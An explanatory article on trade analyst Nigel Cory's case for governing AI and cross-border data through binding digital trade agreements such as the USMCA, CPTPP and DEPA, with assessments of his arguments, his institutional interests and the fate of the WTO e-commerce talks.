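# Nigel Cory on digital trade agreements as a way to govern AI

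## Who Nigel Cory is and what digital trade agreements contain

Nigel Cory is a trade policy analyst and former Australian diplomat. He argues that countries should set common rules for data, artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technology through binding digital trade agreements and cooperation among allied regulators, rather than through separate national regimes. A digital trade agreement is a trade agreement, or a chapter of one, with rules on data, software and services delivered online. The two most influential texts date from 2018 or earlier, some years before AI chatbots became widely used, but their wording is broad enough to cover much of what an AI company does. Cory wants governments to build on these texts. Critics object that such agreements stop governments from imposing requirements on AI companies that may one day be needed.

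### Career and institutional interests

Cory spent eight years in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), where he worked on the G20 and the Doha Round, a long negotiation at the World Trade Organization (WTO). According to Crowell Global Advisors' *Nigel Cory*, he served at the embassy in Malaysia from 2008 to 2011 and then in Afghanistan as deputy director of a joint US-Australian reconstruction team. He then researched Southeast Asia at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. From 2015 to 2024 he was associate director for trade policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. He is now a director at the consultancy Crowell Global Advisors and has been a non-resident fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US research institute, since 2023.

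At ITIF he wrote mainly about cross-border data, intellectual property and technical standards. In June 2022 he spoke at a cyberspace governance forum in Beijing on why China should support binding rules on data flows. His more recent biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Nigel Cory, Crowell Global Advisors*, adds AI, cloud and quantum computing to his subjects. He has kept a link with ITIF since leaving his job there, and ITIF's *Nigel Cory* lists an April 2026 article on Japan's draft code for AI and intellectual property.

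Both employers have a stake in the subject. ITIF describes itself as a nonpartisan nonprofit with editorial independence, and it takes money from corporations, foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as drug makers, telecoms companies and a few foundations. The current list postdates Cory's years on the staff. ITIF holds that "public policy should almost always err on the side of spurring innovation", and one of its centers exists to oppose foreign measures that weaken US technology companies.

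Crowell Global Advisors is a commercial policy consultancy affiliated with the law firm Crowell & Moring. It was called C&M International until October 2024. Crowell & Moring's *C&M International To Become Crowell Global Advisors* (2024), which announced the change, describes work for clients in healthcare, digital technology and manufacturing, including bringing them together with government agencies to seek policy changes. The consultancy offers to help clients "overcome regulatory hurdles".

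Large cloud and AI companies would save money under the rules Cory recommends, because they could serve many countries from the same data centers and keep their code private. Donors to his former employer would therefore gain if governments took his advice, and a consultancy with digital technology clients has reason to welcome it too. These interests are a reason to seek evidence from people without the same stake, but not to dismiss his arguments, which rest on treaty texts that anyone can check.

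### The agreements, and why AI falls under them

Five agreements or negotiations matter to his proposal. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) was signed in November 2018 and took effect in 2020. Its digital trade chapter, Chapter 19, is binding. Eleven countries, including Japan, Canada, Australia and Vietnam, signed the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) in March 2018, and the United Kingdom later joined. Its chapter on electronic commerce, Chapter 14, is also binding. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in 2020, and South Korea later joined. It contains both binding rules and promises to cooperate. The Joint Statement Initiative (JSI) is a negotiation on electronic commerce that a subset of WTO members began in 2019, led by Australia, Japan and Singapore. It produced a finished text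 in July 2024, which would bind the members that bring it into force. The United States and a dozen partners launched the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) in May 2022. It contains no binding rules on digital trade.

The CPTPP and the USMCA both draw on the original Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP). *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations* recounts that the United States helped negotiate the TPP and then abandoned it in January 2017. The remaining eleven countries kept nearly all of the text. Global Affairs Canada's *How to read the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* explains that the new treaty incorporates the old one by reference, apart from a list of suspended provisions. US negotiators then used the TPP's electronic commerce chapter as the starting point for the USMCA. Where the CPTPP and the USMCA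 differ, the USMCA text usually reflects what Washington wanted to tighten.

None of the core rules in either chapter mentions AI, but they apply to it because of how companies build and sell it. A developer may gather training data from users in one country, process it on rented servers in another, and sell access to the finished model over the internet in a third. Information crosses a border at every stage, and a government can block the transfer, require a local server, ask to see the code or charge a duty. Chapter 19 applies to any government measure that affects "trade by electronic means", and its definition of a digital product includes computer programs. The chapter can therefore cover a national AI law, even though its drafters had no such law in mind.

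Diego Marroquín Bitar, a fellow at CSIS, argues in its *Reinforce, Don't Reopen* that the chapter grows more valuable as companies invest in data centers and AI infrastructure across North America. He also concedes that AI raises problems of governance, competition and lost jobs that no trade agreement can currently resolve. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC, 2025) proposed widening the CPTPP chapter to cover AI governance and cloud computing. The existing rules govern the movement of data and software but do not set standards for how an AI system should behave.

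### The four core rules

The USMCA wording is in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), and the CPTPP wording, in English and Chinese, is in the Belt and Road Portal's *Electronic Commerce*.

The first rule protects data flows. Under USMCA Article 19.11, no government may "prohibit or restrict the cross-border transfer of information", including personal information, when the transfer is for the business of a "covered person", meaning an investor, an investment or a service supplier from a treaty partner. Finance has separate rules. CPTPP Article 14.11 first recognizes that each country may have its own requirements for data transfers, then requires governments to allow the transfers. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact finding investigation*, a statement on the USMCA, prefers the later USMCA version because it makes free movement the norm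 and interference the exception.

The exceptions differ too. Both treaties let a government restrict transfers for "a legitimate public policy objective", as long as the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism and restricts transfers no more than the objective requires. The USMCA adds that the measure itself must be "necessary" to the objective. Suppose a country forbids hospitals to send patient records to a foreign company that wants to train a diagnostic model. Under either treaty, the ban conflicts with the main rule and the government has to defend it. Under the USMCA, the government would also have to show that it needed the ban, and a complainant could reply that removing names from the records would have protected patients just as well. A USMCA footnote also rules out measures that treat transfers differently only because they cross a border, if this puts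 foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage.

The rule's scope is uncertain in some cases. Since April 2026, Mexico's tax code has required companies to give the authorities permanent, real-time access to platform data. Marroquín Bitar considers it an open legal question whether this requirement is compatible with the chapter's commitments on data flows.

USMCA and CPTPP differ more sharply on data localization, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country. USMCA Article 19.12, a single sentence, bars a government from making covered persons use or set up servers and other computing facilities inside the country in order to do business there. CPTPP Article 14.13 contains the same prohibition, but it also recognizes that countries may have their own rules on computing facilities, including rules for security and confidentiality, and it includes the same public-policy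 exception that applies to data flows. A CPTPP member that required AI companies to keep users' conversations on domestic servers could therefore argue that the measure served a legitimate objective and went no further than that objective required, a defense that USMCA Article 19.12 does not provide.

The USMCA ban does have exceptions, however. An annex to Chapter 19 confirms that the agreement's general exceptions in Article 32.1 apply to the chapter, including the one for measures necessary to protect public morals. Both treaties also exclude government procurement and information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf. A ministry can therefore require an AI system it buys to run on domestic servers. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) lists the procurement exemption among the chapter's flaws. But the exemption also gives governments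 one of their clearest options under the treaty for pursuing AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI infrastructure, data and models used in their countries.

The source-code clause bars a government from demanding a foreign company's source code, a program's human-readable instructions, as a condition of selling the software. Companies guard this code closely. Brookings notes that the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) treated such demands as part of the wider problem of forced technology transfer in China. CPTPP Article 14.17 protects source code only in mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It also lets a government require changes to the code to make a program comply with the law.

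USMCA Article 19.16 drops the CPTPP article's mass-market limit and its exclusion for infrastructure. It also protects any algorithm expressed in the source code, and defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps" taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. Unlike the CPTPP article, it explicitly allows a regulator or court to require a company to hand over code or an algorithm for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. Critics doubt that this permission is wide enough for routine audits of AI systems.

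The last rule prohibits customs duties on digital trade. USMCA Article 19.3 covers customs duties, fees and other charges on digital products that cross a border electronically, and CPTPP Article 14.3 covers customs duties on electronic transmissions, including their content. Both allow internal taxes that comply with the rest of the agreement, so a country may still charge sales tax on a subscription to a foreign AI service. Brookings points out that WTO members had agreed only to a temporary moratorium, which ministers renewed from one meeting to the next, and that the USMCA makes it permanent among three countries. This rule matters least of the four to AI regulation because it limits a source of revenue without limiting a government's safety powers.

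### Binding rules and promises to cooperate

A binding rule is a treaty commitment that another party can enforce through dispute settlement. Many provisions in digital trade agreements are softer. In the USMCA, for example, the parties "shall endeavor" to exchange information on privacy rules and to strengthen their cooperation on cybersecurity, so a government that tries and fails has not breached the agreement.

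The wording of a DEPA article can mislead readers about whether it is enforceable. The provisions on data flows and localization repeat the CPTPP's mandatory language almost word for word, but an annex to the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry) excludes both from dispute settlement, along with the provisions on encryption and equal treatment for digital products. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore still owe one another those duties under the CPTPP, but South Korea, which is not a CPTPP member, cannot use DEPA to enforce them. The annex does not exclude the article on AI, so a party could in principle take a complaint to arbitration. An arbitrator would have very little to enforce, however, because the article only commits governments to "endeavour to promote" frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI and to take international principles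 into consideration.

Under the USMCA, governments bring cases against each other, so a company that believes a law violates Article 19.12 has to persuade its own government to act. The two governments first hold confidential consultations. If those fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, which takes written submissions, holds at least one hearing and decides by consensus or majority whether there has been a violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcing International Trade Obligations in USMCA* (2020) gives the usual deadline for the panel's report as 150 days after the last panelist is appointed. The panel cannot strike down the law. The Congressional Research Service explains that if the losing government keeps the law and the panel finds that the violation continues, the winner may suspend trade benefits up to a level the panel sets. In practice, that can mean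 higher tariffs on the loser's exports.

A government willing to accept that consequence can therefore keep its law. Brookings' *The USMCA dispute settlement mechanism has been successful* argues that countries comply where compliance is politically achievable, not because the text calls a ruling binding. The results so far support this. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, reports that the United States lifted its safeguard measures on Canadian solar products after a 2022 ruling, and that Mexico withdrew restrictions on agricultural biotechnology after a 2024 ruling. But the United States did not follow a January 2023 panel ruling that sided with Mexico and Canada on the origin rules for cars.

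The panel rulings on JETRO's list concern dairy quotas, solar products, cars and biotechnology, so they offer little guidance on how a panel would interpret Chapter 19 in a case about AI. The most closely related dispute was over Canada's tax on digital services. The United States requested consultations in August 2024. Canada withdrew the tax in June 2025, before any panel had ruled, to advance trade negotiations between the two countries.

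## Cory's case for common rules instead of separate national regimes

Cory's case for more common rules starts with the cost of building digital services. A company that develops an AI model or a cloud network spends heavily before it has any customers, then serves each additional customer cheaply, so it needs a large market. In *Maintaining American Innovation and Technology Leadership*, Cory (2026) told a House trade subcommittee in January that foreign barriers act like "a tax on scale". A country that demands local servers or its own security certificate adds a fixed cost of entry. Companies that stay out lose revenue they could have spent on research, and small companies drop out first because they pay as much for a certificate as large ones do.

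If records cannot leave the country that produced them, AI developers train on less varied data and cannot easily apply improvements from one market in another. Security teams have a similar problem when they cannot combine evidence of an attack from several countries. Cory cites research by Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo, who found that data localization harms 13 of the 14 controls in a leading international cybersecurity standard.

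To show what is at stake, Cory told Congress that the United States exported $730 billion in digitally delivered services in 2024, out of $1.153 trillion in services exports, and ran a digital surplus of $282 billion. That is a good reason for the United States to want open markets. But a government whose country runs a digital deficit with the United States may see it as a reason to build up its own industry, so Cory also needs to show that restrictions hurt the countries that impose them.

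### How restrictions spread

Cory argues that when a large jurisdiction such as the EU regulates a digital field, other governments copy the law and often make it stricter, a pattern he calls "copy-and-ratchet". Companies then face similar laws with different forms, thresholds and local additions, and complying with one does not guarantee compliance with the next. His examples include platform regulation, taxes on digital services, cloud certificates that favor domestic suppliers, and AI laws modeled on the EU's AI Act. He says governments also copy China, which often legislates first on new technology. He accepts that many of these laws have legitimate aims, but says governments also use them as cover for industrial policy.

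Governments often face the same problem at the same time, so similar laws do not prove copying. The growth in restrictions is easier to document. Cory told the subcommittee that 35 countries had barriers to data transfers in 2017 and 62 had them in 2021, while the number of localization measures rose from 67 to 144. Those figures come from *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost* (Cory and Dascoli 2021), a report he wrote at ITIF with Luke Dascoli. When ITIF announced the report, it gave slightly higher totals of 154 measures in 66 countries (ITIF 2021). Either way, the number of measures roughly doubled, but the count depends on judgments about what qualifies as localization. Cory and Dascoli included "de facto" localization, where a law permits transfers but makes them so costly or uncertain that companies store data locally anyway. They warned that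 the EU's privacy law could become the largest example.

In a newer count from October 2025, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, listed 248 digital trade barriers in the Asia-Pacific. Governments had enacted 174 of them and were still developing the other 74. The list covers one region and many kinds of barrier, so it can't show whether localization has kept growing at its earlier pace. The association's members also have the same stake in the subject as ITIF's donors.

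Most WTO rules predate the internet. Cory argues that governments exploit the gaps, and that countries therefore need new rules they can enforce against one another. Enforcement has been weak even where such rules exist. Cory and Sinha (2025), in *The Case for U.S. Leadership on Global Data Governance*, note that no CPTPP member has brought a case against Vietnam over its localization requirements.

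### What the restrictions cost

Cory and Dascoli tried to measure how much data restrictions hurt the country that imposes them. They built an index of data restrictiveness from market-regulation data collected by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and estimated how changes in the index related to economic performance. They calculated that a one-point increase cuts a country's gross trade output by 7 percent and its productivity by 2.9 percent over five years, and raises prices by 1.5 percent in industries that rely on data.

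Help Net Security's *Data-localization policies are spreading rapidly around the world* quotes Dascoli as saying that China added eight localization measures between 2013 and 2018, which helped raise its score by 0.25 points. From that increase, he estimated that trade output fell by 1.7 percent, productivity fell by 0.7 percent, and prices rose by 0.4 percent. These figures are about a quarter of the headline numbers, as expected from a quarter-point rise, so they apply the general estimate to China and do not independently confirm it.

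Other econometric work, on policies from 2006 to 2016, supports the direction of the finding. It links strict data policies to lower imports of data-intensive services, with a larger effect in countries that have better digital networks. But lower imports are a narrower result than lower productivity across an economy, and a government trying to build a domestic cloud industry might welcome them. Both sets of estimates also describe economies before generative AI spread. They make it plausible that localization is expensive, but they do not establish how expensive it is for AI, or whether a particular restriction improves privacy or security enough to justify the cost.

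### Different laws, responsible companies

The common rules Cory wants would still leave countries with different laws. In March 2022, he advised the US Commerce Department on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), which was then in preparation. In *Request for Comments on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework*, Cory (2022) proposed interoperability, under which national rules differ but companies can satisfy several of them together and data can still cross borders. He rejected harmonization, in which countries make their rules the same, usually by adopting one jurisdiction's model.

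Cory gave the example of facial recognition, which one country might ban and another might encourage with safeguards. He saw no reason to take that decision away from either, provided that their rules were not disguised trade barriers and broadly aligned on common problems. A ban covering every supplier would meet the first condition, but a law admitting only domestically owned suppliers would not. This is a substantial concession to national regulation. In his January 2026 testimony, however, he set a stricter test for some measures. He said Congress should presume that localization, unique national certificates and forced disclosure restrict trade unless they are clearly necessary and proportionate.

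For data that crosses borders, Cory relies on the accountability principle, under which a company's legal duties follow the data wherever it is stored or processed. If a hospital software company collects patient records in Australia and processes them in Singapore, Australian privacy law still binds it, provided it has enough of a legal connection to Australia, and the regulator can penalize it for a leak in Singapore. Cory compares this to banking, where supervisors hold a bank responsible for its conduct regardless of where it sends money. On this view, a localization law adds nothing to the regulator's authority. Cory and Dascoli argue that it does not make the data safer either, because security depends on encryption, access controls and staff, and a well-run server in Malaysia is as secure as one in the United Kingdom.

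The principle works less well when a company has no assets or staff in the country whose law it breaks. Cory acknowledges that enforcing a law abroad can be complex. He also takes seriously the complaint that police cannot get evidence from foreign servers quickly enough, noting that about 85 percent of criminal investigations in the EU need electronic evidence. He calls binding trade rules "insufficient on their own" and proposes closer cooperation through faster legal assistance treaties, agreements between regulators, and joint investigations such as the one British and Australian privacy authorities opened in 2020 into the facial recognition company Clearview AI. He wants regulators to consult one another while drafting rules, because laws are much harder to reconcile once they are in force.

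### Two mechanisms in use

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system applies the accountability principle to personal data. A company asks an approved auditor, called an accountability agent, to check its practices against a common set of privacy requirements. A company that passes receives a certificate, which participating countries can treat as evidence of adequate protection without rewriting their privacy laws. The United States and several partners took the system out of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in 2022, partly because China opposed its growth there, and launched the global version in June 2025.

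The certification system is still small. Cory and Sinha count thirteen participating jurisdictions, including associates such as the United Kingdom, and about one hundred certified companies with some 2,000 subsidiaries and other entities between them. They say the system must grow before it becomes a truly useful way to transfer data worldwide. The certificate's legal value also varies by country. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cory (2026) asked Congress to explicitly recognize the certificate as a valid transfer mechanism in US law.

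For AI, the closest equivalent is a "crosswalk" that shows which items correspond in the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Singapore's AI Verify. The NIST framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. AI Verify combines technical tests of an AI system with checks on how the company runs it. If a company has already recorded who is responsible for a system for one framework, it can find the matching item in the other and reuse the record.

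Cory (2025), in *Codeveloping the Model*, suggested that NIST extend this work to the AI governance guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and to national frameworks in the region. The crosswalk reduces duplicate paperwork, but it does not oblige a regulator to accept a test done elsewhere, and both frameworks are voluntary. In 2022, Cory had already identified the reliance on voluntary frameworks as a problem for American diplomacy, because many Asian governments prefer binding rules and NIST has none to offer.

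### The disagreement with the EU

Among democracies, Cory mainly criticizes the EU for its system of "adequacy" decisions. Under this system, personal data can flow freely to another country if the European Commission decides that the country's laws protect it to a standard equivalent to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Cory accepts that the EU may regulate its own market as it likes, provided that it treats European and foreign companies equally, but he denies that it may penalize countries for having different standards. Cory and Sinha add that the Commission had approved only fifteen jurisdictions after nearly a decade, through a process that critics call opaque and inconsistent. The alternative they prefer has fewer participants and covers only companies that seek certification.

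The EU defends its approach by arguing that people should not lose their protection when their data leaves Europe. The GDPR does not require other countries to copy it word for word, and companies can use approved contracts to send data to countries without an adequacy decision. The Commission also presents adequacy as a way to raise standards. In 2024 it reviewed eleven of its adequacy decisions and concluded that the countries and territories they covered had modernized and strengthened their safeguards.

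Cory and the EU both say that protection should follow the data, but they differ over what threatens it. Cory's principle deals with companies that mishandle data. The EU also considers whether a foreign government can force a careful company to hand data over. Its highest court struck down two successive arrangements for transfers to the United States, largely because of American surveillance law. A privacy certificate cannot remove this risk, because a certified company still has to obey its own government.

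In June 2020, Cory objected to the European Commission's plan to require checks on high-risk AI before sale, which was then still a white paper. Two years later he complained that the EU and China leave international cooperation on AI and data until after they have made their own rules, which then become barriers. He wanted regulators to weigh risks against the benefits of innovation and opposed a precautionary approach.

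The EU justifies the AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly with an argument Cory also uses, that one law for the whole bloc protects health, safety and fundamental rights while preventing 27 member states from fragmenting the market with separate laws. The Act's bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before sale. In many cases they carry out the assessment themselves. Most of these high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

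The Act imposes the same duties on European and foreign providers, so it meets the equal-treatment test Cory set in 2022. His stronger complaint is about what happens when other governments adopt versions of it.

### AI sovereignty in Southeast Asia

Vietnam is Cory's leading example. In November 2025, he wrote that its draft AI law sorted systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to low. It required developers of general-purpose models to meet local standards and disclose training data, and it allowed bans on national security grounds. A separate draft law on digital matters would have made companies seek permission before sending "core" or "important" data abroad. The risk levels resemble the EU's, and the two data categories also appear in Chinese law. If Vietnamese officials drew on both, Vietnam is a good example of copy-and-ratchet. Vietnam's National Assembly passed the AI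 law in December 2025, so Cory's criticisms of the draft may not apply to the law in force.

He sees such measures as part of a broader push for AI sovereignty. In January 2026 he called the restrictive form of AI sovereignty "the next iteration of digital protectionism". The November brief, however, described the wish to build local skills and companies as understandable, and distinguished governments that exclude foreign partners from those that use them to develop their own industries.

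For the second group, Cory proposes "codevelopment". The Trump administration wants to export complete packages of American chips, cloud services and models. Cory asks whether Southeast Asian buyers will have to take a fixed package or can choose components, including local ones, and he favors letting them choose. He suggests a competition for preferential access to American computing power, joint pilot projects in farming and health, and exchanges between financial regulators on how they apply existing law to AI. He also advises Washington to talk less about dominance. He points out that China already offers visible projects. A cooperation center in Nanning has signed more than 65 AI projects, 16 of them with ASEAN partners.

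Codevelopment would address the complaint that Southeast Asia only consumes foreign AI. It would do less to reassure a government that fears losing access to that AI, because the underlying technology would remain American. Cory recognizes this fear and asks the US government to explain how providers should manage access to their most advanced training services. But such guidance would not be binding, and a later administration could change it.

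### China and the limits of free data flows

On April 30, 2026, Cory testified on China's data strategy before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He argued that Chinese law restricts the data companies may send abroad, while Chinese authorities can compel Chinese companies to hand over data they hold anywhere in the world. He summed up the apparent strategy as "control the outflow, expand the inflow". Cory conceded that public evidence cannot show whether Beijing deliberately uses its companies' expansion to collect foreign data. He also cited Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, who doubts that China's intelligence law was meant to make companies gather information. Cory responded that China has no independent courts to limit the authorities' access to data and no disclosure rules that would reveal it, so outsiders cannot rely on the authorities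 to show restraint.

The accountability principle has a limit, because holding a company responsible does not protect data if a state can secretly override the company's promises. Cory himself said that "no amount of corporate compliance investment can resolve" this problem. The EU's court applied similar reasoning to the United States. Cory replies that American companies operate under warrants, judicial review and public reporting, and that the OECD's 2022 declaration on government access to data gives democracies a shared standard.

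Cory still wants Congress to pass laws that protect data flows and ban localization, and he wants WTO rules with "narrow, well-defined national security exceptions". He also wants governments to use checklists, certificates and risk ratings to separate trusted jurisdictions from untrustworthy ones, drawing on US restrictions on sending bulk sensitive data to China and other "countries of concern". In 2022 he had already suggested that IPEF partners who accepted common limits on government access could treat data flows among themselves as trusted. But in a speech in Beijing that June he still urged China to accept binding rules, and by 2026 he was giving much more attention to protecting data from China.

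According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026), Cory also said that "there are elements of what China is doing that the U.S. should emulate". He was referring to robotics, where China has announced more than 40 state-funded centers to collect training data and has issued a common format for it. He proposes a shared American pool in which manufacturers keep their raw data and contribute model weights and anonymized material, using standards that NIST develops with industry. This is compatible with his opposition to localization because it coordinates data without requiring it to stay in the country. He blames China's controls for the poor results of its data markets. The first exchange, in Guiyang, traded less than 5 million yuan a year before its restructuring.

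The trusted-jurisdiction list is harder to reconcile with Cory's criticism of Europe, because it would require governments to judge one another's legal systems, as the EU does in an adequacy decision. Cory would, however, apply the test mainly to government access to data rather than every detail of privacy law. Excluding suppliers that failed the test would also cost Southeast Asian governments money. Cory told the commission that Chinese cloud companies in the region were offering new customers discounts of 60 to 80 percent.

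## Which agreements Cory would use and what became of them

### The 2022 ranking

In February 2022, while the Biden administration was still deciding how to return to trade negotiations in Asia, Cory ranked its options in ITIF's *U.S. Options to Engage on Digital Trade and Economic Issues* and put rejoining the CPTPP first. A comprehensive treaty like the CPTPP is enforceable and lets governments trade concessions across subjects. The United States could, for example, lower a tariff on clothing in return for a promise not to require local servers. Cory doubted that the administration would rejoin because the treaty still had too many opponents in American politics.

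Cory wrote that the next best course was to join DEPA or build a regional agreement based on the USMCA's digital chapter. The president could conclude such a deal as an executive agreement, which would take less time than a full trade treaty and would not need a vote in Congress unless US law had to change. Cory admitted that digital-only agreements have a "key flaw" in that they offer other countries no new access to the US market and so give them little reason to negotiate. Singapore would probably sign anyway, but a country that had to give up localization laws would want something in return.

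He rated bilateral digital agreements lower. Australia and Singapore already accepted the rules the United States wanted, so months of negotiation with them would open no new markets. He also criticized the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement for lacking a real way to settle disputes. He thought it better to add digital rules to existing US trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea, whose dispute procedures could then cover the new commitments.

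Cory described IPEF, which President Biden had announced but not yet launched, as "unclear and likely lackluster." An unnamed US official had stressed that it was not a trade deal, and Cory doubted that a framework without binding rules would last or help American companies much. He wrote that "there is simply no substitute for new, binding, and enforceable trade rules" and thought cooperation was useful only when built on them.

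Cory ranked trade and investment frameworks lowest. These are regular talks between two governments about trade problems. But he wrote that USTR had used them effectively in Indonesia and Vietnam, together with tariff preferences, to press for changes to policies such as data localization. So by his account, economic pressure could sometimes produce results without a binding digital rule.

### His design for IPEF

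A month later, in the March 2022 submission in which he argued for interoperability, Cory proposed that IPEF use "conditional linkages" to make up for the market access that Washington would not offer. Governments would get preferential finance, technical training and help from NIST only if they negotiated in good faith on the full range of digital rules. Countries with restrictive laws could take on commitments in stages. He mainly wanted to bring India, Indonesia and Vietnam closer to the American approach, and said even getting Indonesia and Vietnam to take part would be a win.

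He also proposed that Australia, Japan or Singapore hint to Vietnam that they might bring a CPTPP case against its localization rules if it stayed out of IPEF. The United States could not bring the case itself because it had left the treaty, so the plan depended on its allies being willing to use their legal rights on its behalf.

Cory wanted countries to start cooperating on AI before they had written their technical standards. Government experts and companies would first agree on terms, concepts and technical details for AI, facial recognition and connected devices. Each country could then write its own law using the shared vocabulary. For instance, if two countries measured a facial recognition system's error rate the same way, a company could test the system once for both, even if one country tolerated more errors. Cory thought governments needed this work as well as trade rules, because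 rules alone could not keep up with new technology.

Indonesia and Vietnam joined IPEF at its launch in May 2022, which met Cory's minimum for membership. India also joined, but stayed out of the trade negotiations because of concerns about data sovereignty.

### What the agreements say about AI

DEPA was one of the first trade agreements with an article on AI. Its parties recognize the value of ethical and governance frameworks for AI and of making them internationally compatible. They promise to "endeavour" to take account of recognized principles, including "explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values". The article does not define these terms, set a test for an AI system or require one country to accept another's assessment.

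The digital economy agreement between Australia and Singapore has a similar structure. According to ITIF, the treaty contains binding provisions on data flows and source code, while the two countries cooperate on AI under a memorandum of understanding.

These AI provisions fall short of Cory's demand for binding and enforceable rules, but his IPEF proposal did not ask for enforceable AI standards either. He wanted binding rules for data and code, and cooperation among regulators on AI itself. This division is reasonable because governments had little experience of regulating AI in 2020, and a binding standard could have locked in a poor early guess. The drawback is that a country can keep its promises on AI and still write the kind of incompatible law that Cory wants to prevent. The binding rules would help a foreign company only if that law also restricted data transfers, required disclosure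 of source code or broke another enforceable commitment.

### The American reversal in October 2023

The United States had proposed rules at the WTO on data flows, data localization and source code. In late October 2023, at a JSI session in Geneva, USTR withdrew its support for them. A law firm's note, *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks*, adds that Washington had "paused" similar proposals in the IPEF talks earlier that month. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* notes that Congress had approved these negotiating objectives by large majorities, including 385 to 41 in the House.

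USTR said it wanted policy space, the freedom a government keeps to regulate after signing a treaty. Its spokesman said the United States had dropped proposals that "might prejudice or hinder" domestic policy. The decision surprised many members of Congress and close trading partners. Ron Wyden, the Democratic chair of the Senate Finance Committee, warned that China would fill the vacuum.

Cory and Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, replied that November in Lawfare's *China Gains as U.S. Abandons Digital Policy Negotiations*. They argued that USTR's reasoning resembled Beijing's case for controlling its own internet and would help China seek a broad national security exception in trade agreements. They also expected the decision to hurt American AI companies, which depend more on foreign data than their Chinese rivals do because China has a very large home population.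 If USTR was targeting "big tech", they thought the decision would fail, because small companies would suffer most.

The comparison with Beijing is the weaker part of their reply, because governments can want the same freedom for very different purposes, and the CPTPP, which Cory admires, also leaves room for legitimate public policies. The effect on other countries is a more serious concern. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, expected the American decision to prompt governments around the world to reconsider their e-commerce policies.

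Cory and Sacks predicted that localization would probably accelerate, and named India and Indonesia as countries where it could gain support. In January 2026, Cory told Congress that neither country's new data law required localization, although officials were still debating it while implementing the laws.

IPEF's digital trade talks never recovered. Press reports before the November 2023 meeting in San Francisco said that the results would not include digital trade. IPEF members concluded agreements on supply chains, clean energy and anti-corruption, but not on trade, so Washington had no digital rules to tie Cory's proposed benefits to.

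### A weaker WTO agreement, without the United States

The JSI negotiators continued without the American proposals. In December 2023, POLITICO quoted Cory as saying that countries that signed the emerging deal would "remain free to enact" a growing range of discriminatory rules, a comment reproduced in ITIF's *WTO Members Edge Toward 'Disappointing' Digital Trade Deal* (2023). Negotiators finished the text, now called the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, in July 2024, and its treatment of data is consistent with his assessment. ITIF calls it a much weaker version of the USMCA's digital chapter because it neither bans localization nor guarantees data flows.

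By January 2026 Cory was calling the JSI a "useful baseline". He may not have changed his mind about the text, but IPEF had failed and the United States was still outside the CPTPP, so even a weak agreement with dozens of members had become more attractive.

The agreement can become part of WTO law only if all WTO members consent, and India is among those objecting to how its supporters have proceeded. On March 28, 2026, at a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the supporters therefore adopted interim arrangements that would let them apply it among themselves. DFAT's *Joint press release* (2026) put their number at 66, covering about 70 percent of global trade. eTrade for all says 67, and adds that 73 members supported the finished text as of June.

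As of December 2026, the agreement is still not in force. A declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that 45 members must first formally accept it. Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the target. The process is still at an early stage. Switzerland's government, for example, opened a public consultation in October, which Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, reports will run until January 28, 2027.

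The United States has not joined the e-commerce agreement. At a WTO meeting in July, it asked, along with India and Pakistan, whether the director-general could hold the agreement's ratification documents without the consent of all members (Kanth 2026, in *WTO*). Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) lists Brazil among the critics, and Singapore and China among the defenders of the interim arrangements.

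China was therefore defending a digital trade agreement that the United States had helped negotiate and then stayed out of, much as Wyden had warned. The stronger rules might have failed even with American support. China also took part in the negotiation, and it had good reason to resist those rules because its own laws restrict data transfers.

### The end of the ban on digital duties

In 1998, WTO members made a temporary promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. In January 2026, Cory asked for a lasting extension, ideally a permanent one. The promise lapsed two months later, when ministers in Yaoundé failed to agree on how long to renew it.

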